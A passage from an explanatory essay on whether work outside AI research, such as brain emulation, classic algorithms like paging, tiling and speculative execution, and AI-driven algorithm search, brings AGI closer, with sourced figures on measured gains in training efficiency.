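The gap shows that a more efficient way of learning exists, but AI companies may not need it. Patel himself notes that they can afford very wasteful training because they spread its cost over billions of uses. They also hope to automate AI research first and let the automated researchers solve the problem. Brain science would bring AGI closer this way only if AGI needs better sample efficiency and neuroscientists help find it before AI researchers do so on their own.

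### Partial knowledge and the forecasts for emulation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that work towards brain emulation could produce brain-like AI before anyone completes an emulation. An emulation requires an adequate model of every important part of the brain, but a developer who learned how one part works could combine that knowledge with ordinary engineering to build a hybrid based partly on the brain. Bostrom saw this as a reason to be cautious about speeding up emulation research, because the hybrid might be harder to make safe than an emulation.

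*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* argues that emulations, even simplified ones, are unlikely ever to compete with purpose-built AI at intellectual work. Bostrom's point about partial knowledge could hold even if this argument is right, because the argument concerns only the emulations themselves. The fly models are an early example of partial knowledge, but so far they have taught us about how flies taste and see.

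Forecasts of complete brain emulation have started badly. Henry Markram, who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, promised in 2009 to simulate a human brain within ten years, as Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* recalls. The project's most significant recent model, from 2024, simulates 4.2 million neurons of a rat's cortex, about a twenty-thousandth of the number in a human brain. Its builders had no connectome, so they inferred the connections from which cells' branches came close together.

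Current specialists are more cautious about emulating human brains but still hopeful about insect brains. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance*, a summary of the review by Zanichelli and colleagues, suggests that emulations of brains with fewer than a million neurons could arrive within the decade. Such a project would probably cost at most a few hundred million dollars. The full review estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on emulation, so a single well-funded project could speed up progress considerably.

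Neuroscientists in general expect a longer wait. *What are memories made of?*, a survey of the field, asked when somebody would first emulate a worm, a mouse and a human. The table gives the median answers for three levels of confidence.

| Species | 10 per cent likely by | 50 per cent likely by | 90 per cent likely by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
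| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The typical respondent thus gave even the worm only a 10 per cent chance by 2035. Respondents may have disagreed with the specialists partly over how faithful a copy has to be, and partly because the specialists were describing what a funded project could do. The dates for humans are especially rough, because respondents had to choose from a fixed list that jumped from 2095 to 2125, then to 2150 and 2200.

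## Algorithms developed outside AI research

Neuroscientists may one day find a learning algorithm that AI lacks. Other researchers contribute more modestly, by finding ways to do known calculations with less work. Most of them wanted to plan factories, sort files or stop a shared computer from running out of memory, not to build AI. Whether their work brings AGI closer depends on how much algorithms improve and how many of the improvements are used in AI systems.

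A small problem shows how an algorithm can save work without better hardware. Given a list of daily gains and losses, the task is to find the run of consecutive days with the largest total. Take these eight days:

3, −5, 4, 2, −1, 6, −7, 2

The obvious method is to add up each of the 36 possible runs from scratch, which takes 84 additions. A better method starts from each day in turn and keeps a running total, so extending a run by a day takes only one addition, and the total falls to 28.

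The fastest method goes through the list once. For each day, it finds the best total of any run ending on that day. This is the larger of the day's own figure and that figure plus the previous day's best total. For the list above, the totals are 3, −2, 4, 6, 5, 11, 4 and 6. The answer is 11, from the run 4, 2, −1, 6. The method needs only seven additions.

| Method | Additions for 8 days | For 1,000 days | For 1 million days |
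|---|---|---|---|
| Add every run from scratch | 84 | 166,666,500 | about 170 million billion |
| Keep a running total from each day | 28 | 499,500 | about 500 billion |
| Go through the list once | 7 | 999 | 999,999 |

A faster chip would speed up all three methods equally, but the fastest method's advantage over the slowest grows with the length of the list, from 12-fold for eight days to about 167,000-fold for a thousand. An algorithm's complexity is how its work grows with the size of its input. For n days, the work grows roughly as n³ for the slowest method, n² for the next and n for the fastest.

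### How fast algorithms improve

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) traces the history of this problem and 112 others. Ulf Grenander proposed the problem in 1977 with the n³ method and soon found the n² one. Kadane found the single-pass method in 1982. The complexity cannot be lowered further, because any method has to look at every number at least once.

Sherry and Thompson chose their problems from 57 computer science textbooks and used more than 1,137 research papers to find when each algorithm appeared. They grouped algorithms that solve the same problem into a family, and counted a new one as an improvement only if it lowered the family's worst-case complexity, which describes the work needed for the hardest inputs of a given size.

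Just under half the algorithm families had improved little or not at all, while 14 per cent had improved by more than 1,000 per cent a year on average, mostly because researchers replaced an exponential algorithm with a polynomial one. Gordon (2021), in *How quickly do algorithms improve?*, compares an exponential problem to guessing the combination of a lock. Each extra ten-digit dial multiplies the possibilities by ten, so a thief could try every setting of four dials but not of fifty. The number of steps in a polynomial algorithm grows only as a fixed power of the problem size n, such as n² or n³. No realistic improvement in hardware can make up for the difference on large problems.

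For the other families, the comparison with hardware depends on the size of the problem.

| Size of the problem (n) | Families that improved faster than hardware | Yearly improvement of the median family |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Sherry and Thompson's main finding, that 30 to 43 per cent of algorithm families matched or beat hardware, applies only to the two larger problem sizes. The median family would have beaten hardware only on problems with about a trillion items. Most families improved in a few large steps, so the yearly figures average in long periods without improvement. Researchers improved 34 per cent of the families then known in the 1970s, and the share fell in later decades. Some algorithms may already be as good as they can be, and researchers may have found the easier improvements first.

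Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, had earlier measured how well actual programs performed. The six domains were logic puzzles called satisfiability (SAT) problems, game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, planning and scheduling, and machine learning. She estimated that the gains from better algorithms were 50 to 100 per cent as large as those from better hardware. Programs in SAT competitions became 5 to 15 per cent faster a year, while some programs for planning problems roughly doubled in speed each year. Chess programs gained about 50 points a year on the Elo rating scale over four decades, and perhaps half of that came from hardware.

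AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* gives the same range of 50 to 100 per cent, "with low confidence". The page consists of excerpts from Grace's report, so it is not a second measurement.

Grace warned that her sample probably overstated progress. People tend to write about algorithms that have improved a lot, and easily measured abilities may improve faster than the ones people care about. Her SAT figures illustrate the problem, since surveys that chose their test cases afterwards showed much faster progress than the competitions did. Sherry and Thompson avoided some of this bias by taking whatever the textbooks covered, which may be why they found so many families that had hardly changed.

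Grace also found smooth progress where Sherry and Thompson found jumps. Both can be true because many small changes can make a program faster without changing its worst-case complexity. Averaging across problems also makes progress look smoother. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) looked at 21 years of commercial software for mixed-integer problems, which are planning problems where some answers must be whole numbers. With the hardware held fixed, speed on 1,892 test problems doubled about every 13 months. The trend was remarkably steady, partly because it combined problems of very different difficulty.

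### When the worst case misleads

A worst-case figure describes how an algorithm performs on the hardest possible input, which users may never meet. The best-known example is linear programming, the task of finding the best plan when the goal and all the limits are weighted sums. A factory might use it to decide how much of each product to make with the steel and labour it has. The possible plans form a many-sided solid, and at least one best plan always lies at a corner. The simplex method, which George Dantzig devised in the 1940s, moves from corner to corner as long as the result improves.

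In 1972 mathematicians constructed problems on which simplex takes an exponential number of steps. *Beyond the Worst-Case Analysis of Algorithms (Introduction)* (2020) notes that in practice the number is almost always polynomial. Researchers later found methods with far better worst-case guarantees, but according to *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* (2025), simplex is still an essential part of all linear programming software.

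Daniel Spielman and Shang-Hua Teng proposed an explanation in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*. They added a little random noise to the numbers in a problem and calculated how long simplex takes on average. The noise breaks up the contrived cases, which makes the average running time polynomial. Their original guarantee was very loose, since it grew with the 86th power of the number of limits. After two decades of improvements by several groups, Bach and Huiberts (2025), in *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, proved a bound on the number of steps that grows only with a power of the logarithm of that number. *Beyond Smoothed Analysis* argues that even this approach does not fully explain why simplex is fast. People relied on simplex for decades before anyone could explain why it worked, just as they now rely on deep learning without such an explanation.

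Worst-case complexity can also make an algorithm look better than it is. The ordinary way to multiply two square matrices (tables of numbers) with N rows each takes about N³ multiplications. The Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm of 1990 and its successors have a much lower complexity, but Sherry and Thompson know of no working implementation, because the overhead would outweigh the saving on any practical problem. To check whether such cases were common, they reconstructed the actual number of steps for 65 per cent of their algorithm families and found gains nearly identical to those calculated from complexity alone. Matrix multiplication is therefore an exception, but an important one for AI, because it makes up most of the arithmetic in training a large model.

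In their survey, Sherry and Thompson also left out approximate methods, and they did not count an algorithm as better if it only used less memory or spread the same work over more processors. Much of the useful recent work on AI systems falls into these categories, so general rates of algorithmic progress cannot be used to measure how much AI gains. Measuring that gain requires tracing particular ideas from their origin to their use.

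### Backpropagation

To train a neural network, a program has to calculate how a slight change to each weight would affect the error. It could do this by changing one weight at a time and running the network again. For a network with a million weights, that would take about a million runs each time it updated the weights.

Reverse-mode differentiation gets the same information from one run. The program stores the intermediate results as it calculates the output and then works backwards from the error. At each step it uses the chain rule of calculus to find how much that step's inputs affected the error, and passes the result to the step before. For a typical network, the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. A network with a million weights therefore needs the equivalent of about three runs instead of a million, and the saving grows with the size of the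 network.

Seppo Linnainmaa described the general method behind backpropagation in a 1970 master's thesis in Helsinki, while studying how rounding errors build up in long calculations. Control engineers had used similar backward calculations in the 1960s to plan the paths of aircraft and rockets. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made the method famous in AI in 1986, when they showed that networks trained with it could learn useful internal features.

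This is by far the largest saving among the cases here, but it is weak evidence of a spillover. Several neural network researchers derived the method independently, so the earlier work may have saved them little or no time. They also had to change the networks, because early artificial neurons switched abruptly between on and off. This left backpropagation no slope to follow, and it became useful only with units that respond smoothly.

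### Paging

The history of PagedAttention is much clearer, because its developers said they got the idea from paging, which operating systems have used since the 1960s to share a computer's memory among programs. The system gives each program small pages of equal size wherever there is room, rather than one long stretch of memory, and keeps a table of where each page is.

Companies that run language models have a similar problem. While a model writes an answer, it keeps a store of numbers, called the KV cache, for every token it has read or written. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) calculates that a model with 13 billion parameters needs 800 kilobytes per token, or up to 1.6 gigabytes for one request. Earlier systems couldn't predict an answer's length, so they reserved enough memory for the longest possible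 one. In tests, only 20 to 38 per cent of the reserved memory held anything useful.

PagedAttention divides the cache into blocks, each holding 16 tokens by default, and assigns a block only when the model needs it. A chip can then hold more requests and process them together. Kwon and colleagues' system handled two to four times as many requests as the best earlier systems, with the same delay for users.

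The idea came from outside AI, but it needed changes to work. Kwon and colleagues had to write new code for the graphics processing units (GPUs) that run the models, because the existing code was written for caches stored in one piece. Looking up the blocks made the attention step, in which the model relates each token to the others, 20 to 26 per cent slower. If the system has to discard a block, it can recalculate the contents from the text, which an operating system cannot do.

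*vAttention* (Prabhu, Nayak et al., 2024) showed that this adaptation has continuing drawbacks. PagedAttention had become the standard method, so each new piece of attention code needed a paged version, and some were up to 42 per cent slower than the originals. Prabhu and colleagues instead used the chip maker's existing memory functions, so they could leave the attention code unchanged, although they had to modify the chip's driver to get smaller pages. This more direct use of the outside technology let their system serve up to 1.23 times as many requests as paged versions of the same code.

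Paging makes models cheaper to run, but Kwon and colleagues did not expect it to help much with ordinary training, where the size of everything is known beforehand. So it does little to shrink the compute gap measured by training runs. It can still help indirectly by making experiments cheaper or speeding up training in which a model learns from its own answers.

### Tiling

Programmers have long divided large tables into tiles small enough to fit in a processor's fastest memory. Moving a number from main memory can take much longer than multiplying it, so a program saves time by doing everything it can with one tile before fetching the next.

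In attention, a model scores every token against every other, so 10,000 tokens produce 100 million scores. The standard method writes this table of scores to the GPU's main memory and reads it back. Tri Dao and colleagues showed in *FlashAttention* (2022) how to compute the table in tiles and write only the final result to main memory.

Ordinary tiling was not enough, because the model has to turn each row of scores into shares that add up to 1, and each share depends on the whole row. FlashAttention keeps a running total and corrects its earlier results as it goes, so the final result is exact. Suppose the first tile's scores, once converted to positive numbers, add up to 4, and the next tile's also add up to 4. The total has doubled, so the program halves the shares it gave to the first tile. People working on neural networks developed this way of correcting the shares, although tiling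 itself came from outside AI.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that FlashAttention makes attention two to four times as fast. Later versions depended more on particular chips. According to *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), FlashAttention-3 is 1.5 to 2 times as fast as its predecessor because it uses features of Nvidia's H100 chip to fetch new data while still calculating.

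FlashAttention does slightly more arithmetic than the method it replaced. During training it recalculates some scores instead of storing them, because recalculating them is quicker than fetching them. Measuring algorithmic efficiency strictly in FLOP would show a small loss, even though developers can train a model in less time on the same chips. Measurements of algorithmic efficiency can therefore miss some of the improvements that AI has taken from the rest of computing.

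### Speculative execution

Modern processors often reach a point where the next instruction depends on a result that isn't ready. They predict which path the program will take and start on it without waiting, then discard the work if the prediction was wrong. Chip designers call this speculative execution, and it became common in the 1990s.

A language model faces a similar delay because it writes one token at a time and each depends on those before it. For each token, the chip must fetch all the model's weights from memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic, so checking several tokens together takes hardly any longer than producing one. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them all at once. The large model keeps the guesses before the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. If the small model guesses four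 tokens and each has an 80 per cent chance of passing, each pass of the large model produces an average of 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + 0.51 + 0.41 ≈ 3.4 tokens.

Yaniv Leviathan, Matan Kalman and Yossi Matias at Google published the method in 2022 and reported that it made a large model two to three times as fast. They took the idea from processors, whose guesses are either right or wrong. Because a language model chooses its words partly at random, they needed a rule for accepting guesses that would leave the large model's probabilities unchanged. If the large model assigns a guessed token at least as high a probability as the small model did, the program keeps it. Otherwise, the program keeps it with a probability equal to the large model's estimate divided by the small model's. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the large model assigns a higher probability than the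 small model did.

Like FlashAttention, speculative decoding saves time but not FLOP, because the discarded guesses are extra work.

### Newton–Schulz iteration

Muon, a training method from 2024, relies on mathematics from long before AI. In 1933 Günther Schulz published a way to invert a matrix by repeated multiplication. A related procedure adjusts a matrix so that it stretches its inputs equally in every direction, by repeatedly replacing each stretching factor s with 1.5s − 0.5s³. A factor of 0.5 becomes 0.69, then 0.87, 0.98 and 0.999, approaching 1.

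Backpropagation calculates how each weight affects the error, and an optimiser uses the results to set how far each weight changes. The proposed changes for a layer form a matrix, and a few directions often dominate it. Muon evens out the directions before applying the changes, so that the network also learns in the weaker ones. Exact methods for doing this are slow on GPUs, so Muon uses the Newton–Schulz procedure, which consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications that GPUs do quickly.

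Keller Jordan and his collaborators developed Muon for the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. Muon made training about 1.35 times as fast as the previous record. The team had to change the formula so that five rounds were enough, even with low-precision numbers, and accepted factors only roughly equal to 1. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, made further changes to keep training stable in larger models and used Muon to train Kimi K2. Its researchers had found in smaller experiments that Muon needed about half the compute of the usual optimiser, though such gains can vary with model size.

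Schulz's procedure had been available for ninety years, but nobody knew that evening out the changes would help a neural network. Only people training neural networks were likely to discover this.

In the last four cases, people working in AI adapted an idea from outside the field that was already public and well understood. This supports the argument's third premise, that additions reach the people who build AI. But it doesn't show that AI advances when nobody works on it. The people who adapted these ideas were mostly trying to make language models faster or cheaper, which counts as undirected research only in the wider sense that includes AI work not aimed at AGI. They might also have invented some of these methods without the precedent, since a programmer who sees that most of the memory reserved for the KV cache is wasted has a strong reason to find a fix.

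### A large gain with little effect on AI

A list of successful transfers does not show how often an improved algorithm reaches AI. Linear programming is a useful test because its gains are among the largest on record. *Measuring the Pace of Innovation*, an earlier draft of Sherry and Thompson's study, quotes a well-known estimate for one production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 and took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000, which multiply to a 43-million-fold improvement. Sherry and Thompson warn that this is a single case.

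The gains for mixed-integer problems were even larger. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites an estimate that software improvements alone made solving them 780,000 times faster between 1991 and 2015. With hardware improvements included, the total speedup was about 450 billion-fold.

These gains had little visible effect on the AI models of the same period. Developers train neural networks by repeatedly adjusting the weights in the direction that reduces the error, and the relationship between the weights and the error is far too irregular for a linear program to represent. A faster solver therefore does not speed up any major step in training. Solvers do have related uses. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* uses mixed-integer solvers to find statistical models that depend on only a few variables. An AI company might use similar software to plan deliveries or assign jobs to machines, but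 a 780,000-fold gain in such a task does not make a language model noticeably cheaper to train.

AI has also recently influenced some algorithms in other fields. *cuPDLPx* (2025) presents a linear programming solver for GPUs, chips that AI companies have made far more powerful by funding their development. The simplex method runs poorly on GPUs because each step depends on the last, so the solver uses a method whose main operation is multiplying by a matrix.

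A better algorithm from outside AI research helps AI only if AI systems perform the operation it improves, or if somebody finds a way to make them perform it. Improvements in linear programming, for example, did not help AI by themselves.

### Amdahl's law

Even a faster version of something AI systems do all the time may have little effect on the total. The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a program leaves the rest as slow as before. If a routine takes a fraction p of the run time and becomes s times as fast, the whole program speeds up by:

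1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

If a routine takes 20 per cent of a program's run time, making it ten times as fast reduces that to 2 per cent of the original run time. The other 80 per cent is unchanged, so the whole program becomes 1 / 0.82 ≈ 1.22 times as fast. Even if the routine took no time at all, the program would be only 1.25 times as fast as it was originally. A second tenfold improvement to the same routine would therefore speed up the program by only about another 2 per cent.

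Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an AI system that made an important matrix multiplication routine 23 per cent faster, which cut the training time of Google's Gemini models by 1 per cent. The routine must therefore have taken about 5 per cent of the training time, so no improvement to it alone could have saved more than that.

The law also explains why PagedAttention could slow the attention step by a fifth or more and still be worthwhile. Attention was only part of the work, and the memory PagedAttention freed let the chip handle many more requests at once.

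Algorithms developed outside AI research usually speed up only particular routines, so the speed-up reported for one of them overstates its contribution to AI. Backpropagation was so valuable because it applied to nearly all the work of training. A practical method of multiplying matrices with half the work would also be very valuable, but the theoretical advances since 1990 have not produced one.

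### Algorithms found by AI systems

The improvement to Gemini's training came from AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models search for better algorithms. A person describes the problem, provides a program that already works, and writes an evaluator that scores any alternative. Gemini models then suggest changes to the program. The evaluator scores the changed programs, and the best ones become the starting point for further changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) compares the process to natural selection.

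Google DeepMind also reported that AlphaEvolve found a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovered an average of 0.7 per cent of Google's worldwide computing resources, and that it made an implementation of FlashAttention up to 32.5 per cent faster. AlphaEvolve also found a way to multiply two 4 by 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best method known since 1969. That is a notable mathematical result, but a 2 per cent saving on one kind of small matrix is unlikely to change the cost of training.

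A 1 per cent cut in the training time of a frontier model is worth a lot of money, but it would bring forward the arrival of AGI by only a little over a day, assuming the 15-fold yearly growth in effective compute used in the earlier worked example.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a report on the system's first year, describes many more uses. Engineers regularly used the system to design Google's AI chips, and in two days it found better rules for managing fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These are Google DeepMind's own figures, and the report gives no newer number for the cost of training Gemini. Klarna's result is also weak evidence that frontier models would see similar gains, because their developers have usually removed the easy inefficiencies already.

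Other groups have built similar systems, including Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2025), which writes low-level GPU code for the company's products, with reported speed-ups of 1.25 to 17 times on individual tasks. Amdahl's law applies here too, because these speed-ups are for individual routines rather than whole training runs.

The NanoGPT speedrun gives a better idea of the effect on total training time, at least for a small model. The record fell about 28-fold, from 45 minutes to 96.8 seconds, before *Aster* (2026), an AI system for scientific research, lowered it to 95.2 seconds. This gain of 1.6 per cent followed gains of 0.9 and 1.3 per cent by two other AI systems. Together the three systems cut the record time by less than 4 per cent, but they started after people had already found most of the large improvements.

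AI systems have made larger gains on programs that people had tuned less thoroughly. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026), AI agents raised a small language model's score on a set of tests from 0.16 to 0.22 while keeping the 90-minute limit on training. One of their main changes, using a FlashAttention-style routine in every layer, saved enough time to train the model on more text, but people had already adapted that method for AI. In *AutoScientists* (2026), which also used a small model, a team of agents needed 34 experiments to reach a result that took a single agent 65.

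These systems make it harder to separate directed from undirected research. Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve as a general tool, and customers use it to plan delivery routes and simulate chip manufacturing. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) applies it to calculations on encrypted data. Any Google Cloud customer has been able to use it since July 2026, according to an update to *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025). A logistics company that pays for better routes has no interest in AGI, but its money supports a tool that Google also uses to train Gemini. Improvements in Gemini can in turn make AlphaEvolve better at problems unrelated to AI.

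AI systems could also do some of the work of adapting outside algorithms for use in AI. Schulz's procedure went unused in deep learning until someone working on neural networks saw a purpose for it. An AI system that could search the older literature and test each idea in a training run might find such uses sooner, which would make unused outside algorithms more useful to AI developers.

So far, people decide what these systems look for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent months adjusting their instructions and scoring rules before AlphaEvolve produced valid solutions to their mathematical problems. Google's engineers were aiming at better AI when they wrote an evaluator that rewarded faster training of Gemini, even though the language models suggested the code.

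## Efficiency gains in AI training

The speed-up of one routine is a poor guide to how much compute it takes to train a whole model. Researchers therefore measure improvement in AI methods by comparing how much compute complete training methods need to produce equally good models.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measures a new method's improvement over an old one by its compute-equivalent gain. If the old method needs an amount of compute C to produce a model of a certain quality, and the new method needs C / f(C) to produce an equally good one, the gain is f(C). For example, if the old method takes 10²⁰ FLOP and the new one takes 10¹⁹, the gain at C = 10²⁰ is 10. "Method" covers everything except the amount of compute, from network design to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more text. Quality usually means the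 loss, or prediction error, on text the model has not seen, although some researchers use test scores instead.

The gain is written as a function of compute, f(C), because it can differ between small and large runs. If a change halves the compute needed at every scale, f(C) is always 2. The gain from a scale-dependent improvement changes with the amount of compute, and usually grows with it. If the old method cannot reach the new one's level at all, as Christiano said of old chess programs, the gain cannot be calculated.

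### The early estimates

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI estimated how much compute it took to train a network to match AlexNet, the network behind deep learning's success in image recognition in 2012. By 2019 the amount had fallen 44-fold. Cotra based her estimate of the rate of algorithmic progress mainly on this study.

Four years later, Anson Ho and others at Epoch AI made a similar estimate for language models. They fitted a statistical model to hundreds of published systems and concluded that efficiency had grown about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, or roughly threefold a year. Alexander used this rate to correct Cotra's forecast.

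The calculation assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given date. In *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), a review for Epoch AI, Ho accepts that this is false and calls Parker Whitfill's argument against the assumption "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal". Whitfill argued that the assumption could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than calculated.

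Another problem is that nobody had shown which inventions produced the gain. This kind of statistical model attributes any improvement that growth in compute cannot explain to better methods, but it does not identify those methods.

### Adding up the inventions

To find which inventions had made training more efficient, Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one part at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. An older activation function, the rule that turns a unit's input into its output, raised the requirement by a factor of 1.17. An older way of marking word order raised it by 1.44, and a simpler optimiser by 1.67. The largest factor, 1.87, came from moving the normalisation steps, which keep the numbers inside the network within a manageable range, back to their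 older position. Common learning-rate schedules differed by less than 5 per cent.

These gains overlap. If they multiplied, moving from the networks used before the Transformer to a modern network would give a 21.7-fold gain at this scale, but the researchers measured a 7.9-fold gain when they compared the two directly. Similarly, four changes made since 2017 should have given a 3.55-fold gain together but gave only 1.33-fold.

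The researchers suggest that an old part may work worse in a new network than in the one it came from, just as a Model T engine might perform worse in a modern car than in a Model T. Removing one part at a time would then exaggerate each part's contribution. An engineer who makes a small model 40 per cent cheaper to train therefore can't assume that a company with a different set of improvements would gain as much.

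Some improvements are hard to test in such small models, so Gundlach and colleagues took estimates from other studies. They attributed a gain of about threefold to better data, twofold to mixture-of-experts designs (in which only part of the network processes each token), and 1.6-fold to better ways of splitting text into tokens. Even with these included, the total gain was about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

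### Gains that grow with compute

Much of the difference may come from scale. Before the Transformer, developers mostly used LSTM (long short-term memory) networks, which read a text one token at a time and carry a summary forward. Gundlach and colleagues trained both kinds at a range of sizes and found that loss followed this formula:

loss = 1.9 + A × C^(−α)

The 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove, A is a constant, and α determines how quickly the rest shrinks as compute grows. The estimated α is 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer. Using ten times as much compute therefore cuts the avoidable loss by about 14 per cent for the LSTM and 19 per cent for the Transformer.

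This small difference compounds as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. On these curves, the Transformer's advantage slightly more than doubles with every tenfold increase in its compute.

Changing the balance between model size and training text also brought larger gains at larger scales. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use most of their extra compute for larger models. With a hundred times the compute, their rule makes the model about 29 times as large and the training text about 3.5 times as long. DeepMind researchers found in 2022 that model and text should grow by the same factor, so each would become ten times as large. Developers call this the Chinchilla rule, after the model DeepMind trained to test it. The change makes little difference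 at the scales Kaplan's team studied but a large difference in much bigger training runs.

Gundlach and colleagues extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical figure for notable models in 2023. Because the gains multiply, the shares in the table are shares of the logarithm of the total gain.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to Transformer, scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352x | 72% |
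| From Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7x | 16% |
| Everything else they counted, including mixture of experts | 2.6x | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360x | 100% |

Two scale-dependent improvements account for 88 per cent of the reconstructed gain. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, all the changes together might raise efficiency about 20-fold. That is less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, would give in ten years.

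The total of 3,360 is sensitive to the estimates behind it. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves roughly five orders of magnitude beyond the largest LSTM they trained. Changing the difference between the two values of α by up to 25 per cent in either direction would put the total anywhere from 485 to 35,860, even with the curve fixed to the measured result at 10¹⁶ FLOP. An earlier version of the study, described in Ho's review, gave more than 20,000 at 10²³ FLOP.

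The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published little about scaling LSTMs. Better settings might narrow the gap, as they did for the simpler optimiser. Researchers long thought it was much worse for Transformers, until others found settings that nearly eliminated the difference.

The finding that scale matters is better supported than the estimated size of the gain. The effect of scale appears within the range of the experiments, and other researchers had found that Transformers improve faster with scale than LSTMs in speech recognition. Other kinds of improvement may behave differently. The study included no experiments on data, and it leaves out anything developed after 2023 or done after a model's initial training.

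### Two growth rates for the same models

When an efficiency gain depends on scale, its growth over time depends on which model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of modern mixture-of-experts Transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. They calculate that the gain over an LSTM grows by about 63 per cent a year, while the gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at twofold.

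The table shows how this works, starting from an invented gain of 100 over the LSTM.

| Year | Gain over an LSTM | Gain over an ordinary Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100x | 2x |
| 2 | 163x | 2x |
| 3 | 266x | 2x |

Nobody invents a new method during these three years. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows because developers train models with more compute, and the Transformer makes better use of it. But no developer would go back to an LSTM, so this growing advantage does not reduce the compute needed to train the next model below what the Transformer already requires.

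Byrnes applied this point to Epoch AI's estimate in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). He argued that if developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then changed only the amount of compute, Epoch's method would still have found rapid algorithmic progress. He thinks the reported halving of the compute requirement every eight months is mostly an artefact of this kind.

Forecasters who multiply growth in compute by growth in efficiency usually treat the two as independent. If much of the efficiency growth comes from using more compute, a shortage of chips would slow both.

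Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

Here T is training compute and A is the quality of the algorithms. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 200 has no effect until T also grows. The unused improvements in algorithms would be an example of an overhang, which is a stock of one input that takes effect only when a missing input arrives.

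Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a less restrictive explanation. Developers may have found improvements that suit large runs because they were planning large runs. If chips became scarce, they could look for other kinds of improvement. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) treats scale dependence as only weak evidence that past algorithmic progress is a bad guide to the future. Ho points out in the review that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent algorithms do.

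### The contribution of data

A model's training data can improve as much as its design. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, compared the two. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published model recipe and a public text dataset, then trained small models on different combinations of recipe and dataset. They used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP per run and scored the models on ten fairly easy sets of questions.

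At the largest size, replacing the 2019 text with the 2025 text gave a 12.0-fold gain, whereas replacing the recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted for. The 2025 collection drew on scrapes of the whole web, filtered by a program trained to predict which pages would improve a model.

Multiplied together, the two gains would come to about 44-fold, but the measured combined gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. Patel and Han say the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent, because adding a separate effect for each explains 88 per cent of the variation in test scores. When measured in compute, however, the gains overlap, much as those in Gundlach's experiments do.

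Better filtering may also help large models less than small ones. A small model can retain little, so its developers have to choose the text carefully. A large model can learn from more text of mixed quality, and strict filtering would leave so little that its developers would have to train on the same pages many times. The measured benefit also depends on the test. Models trained on a varied collection that included computer code, patents and legal opinions scored worse than models trained on plain web pages, probably because the questions were about ordinary English text.

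Patel and Han think work on models was valuable mainly because it made larger runs possible. As developers add parameters and chips, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow. A change that prevents these problems may save hardly any compute in a small model, so a compute-equivalent gain measured there would miss most of its value.

Most of the text collections in the study are selections from the same web archive, and developers can improve a fixed supply of text only so much. The experiment did not test text written by AI models or paid experts, which might add to the supply.

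### Why the yearly rates differ

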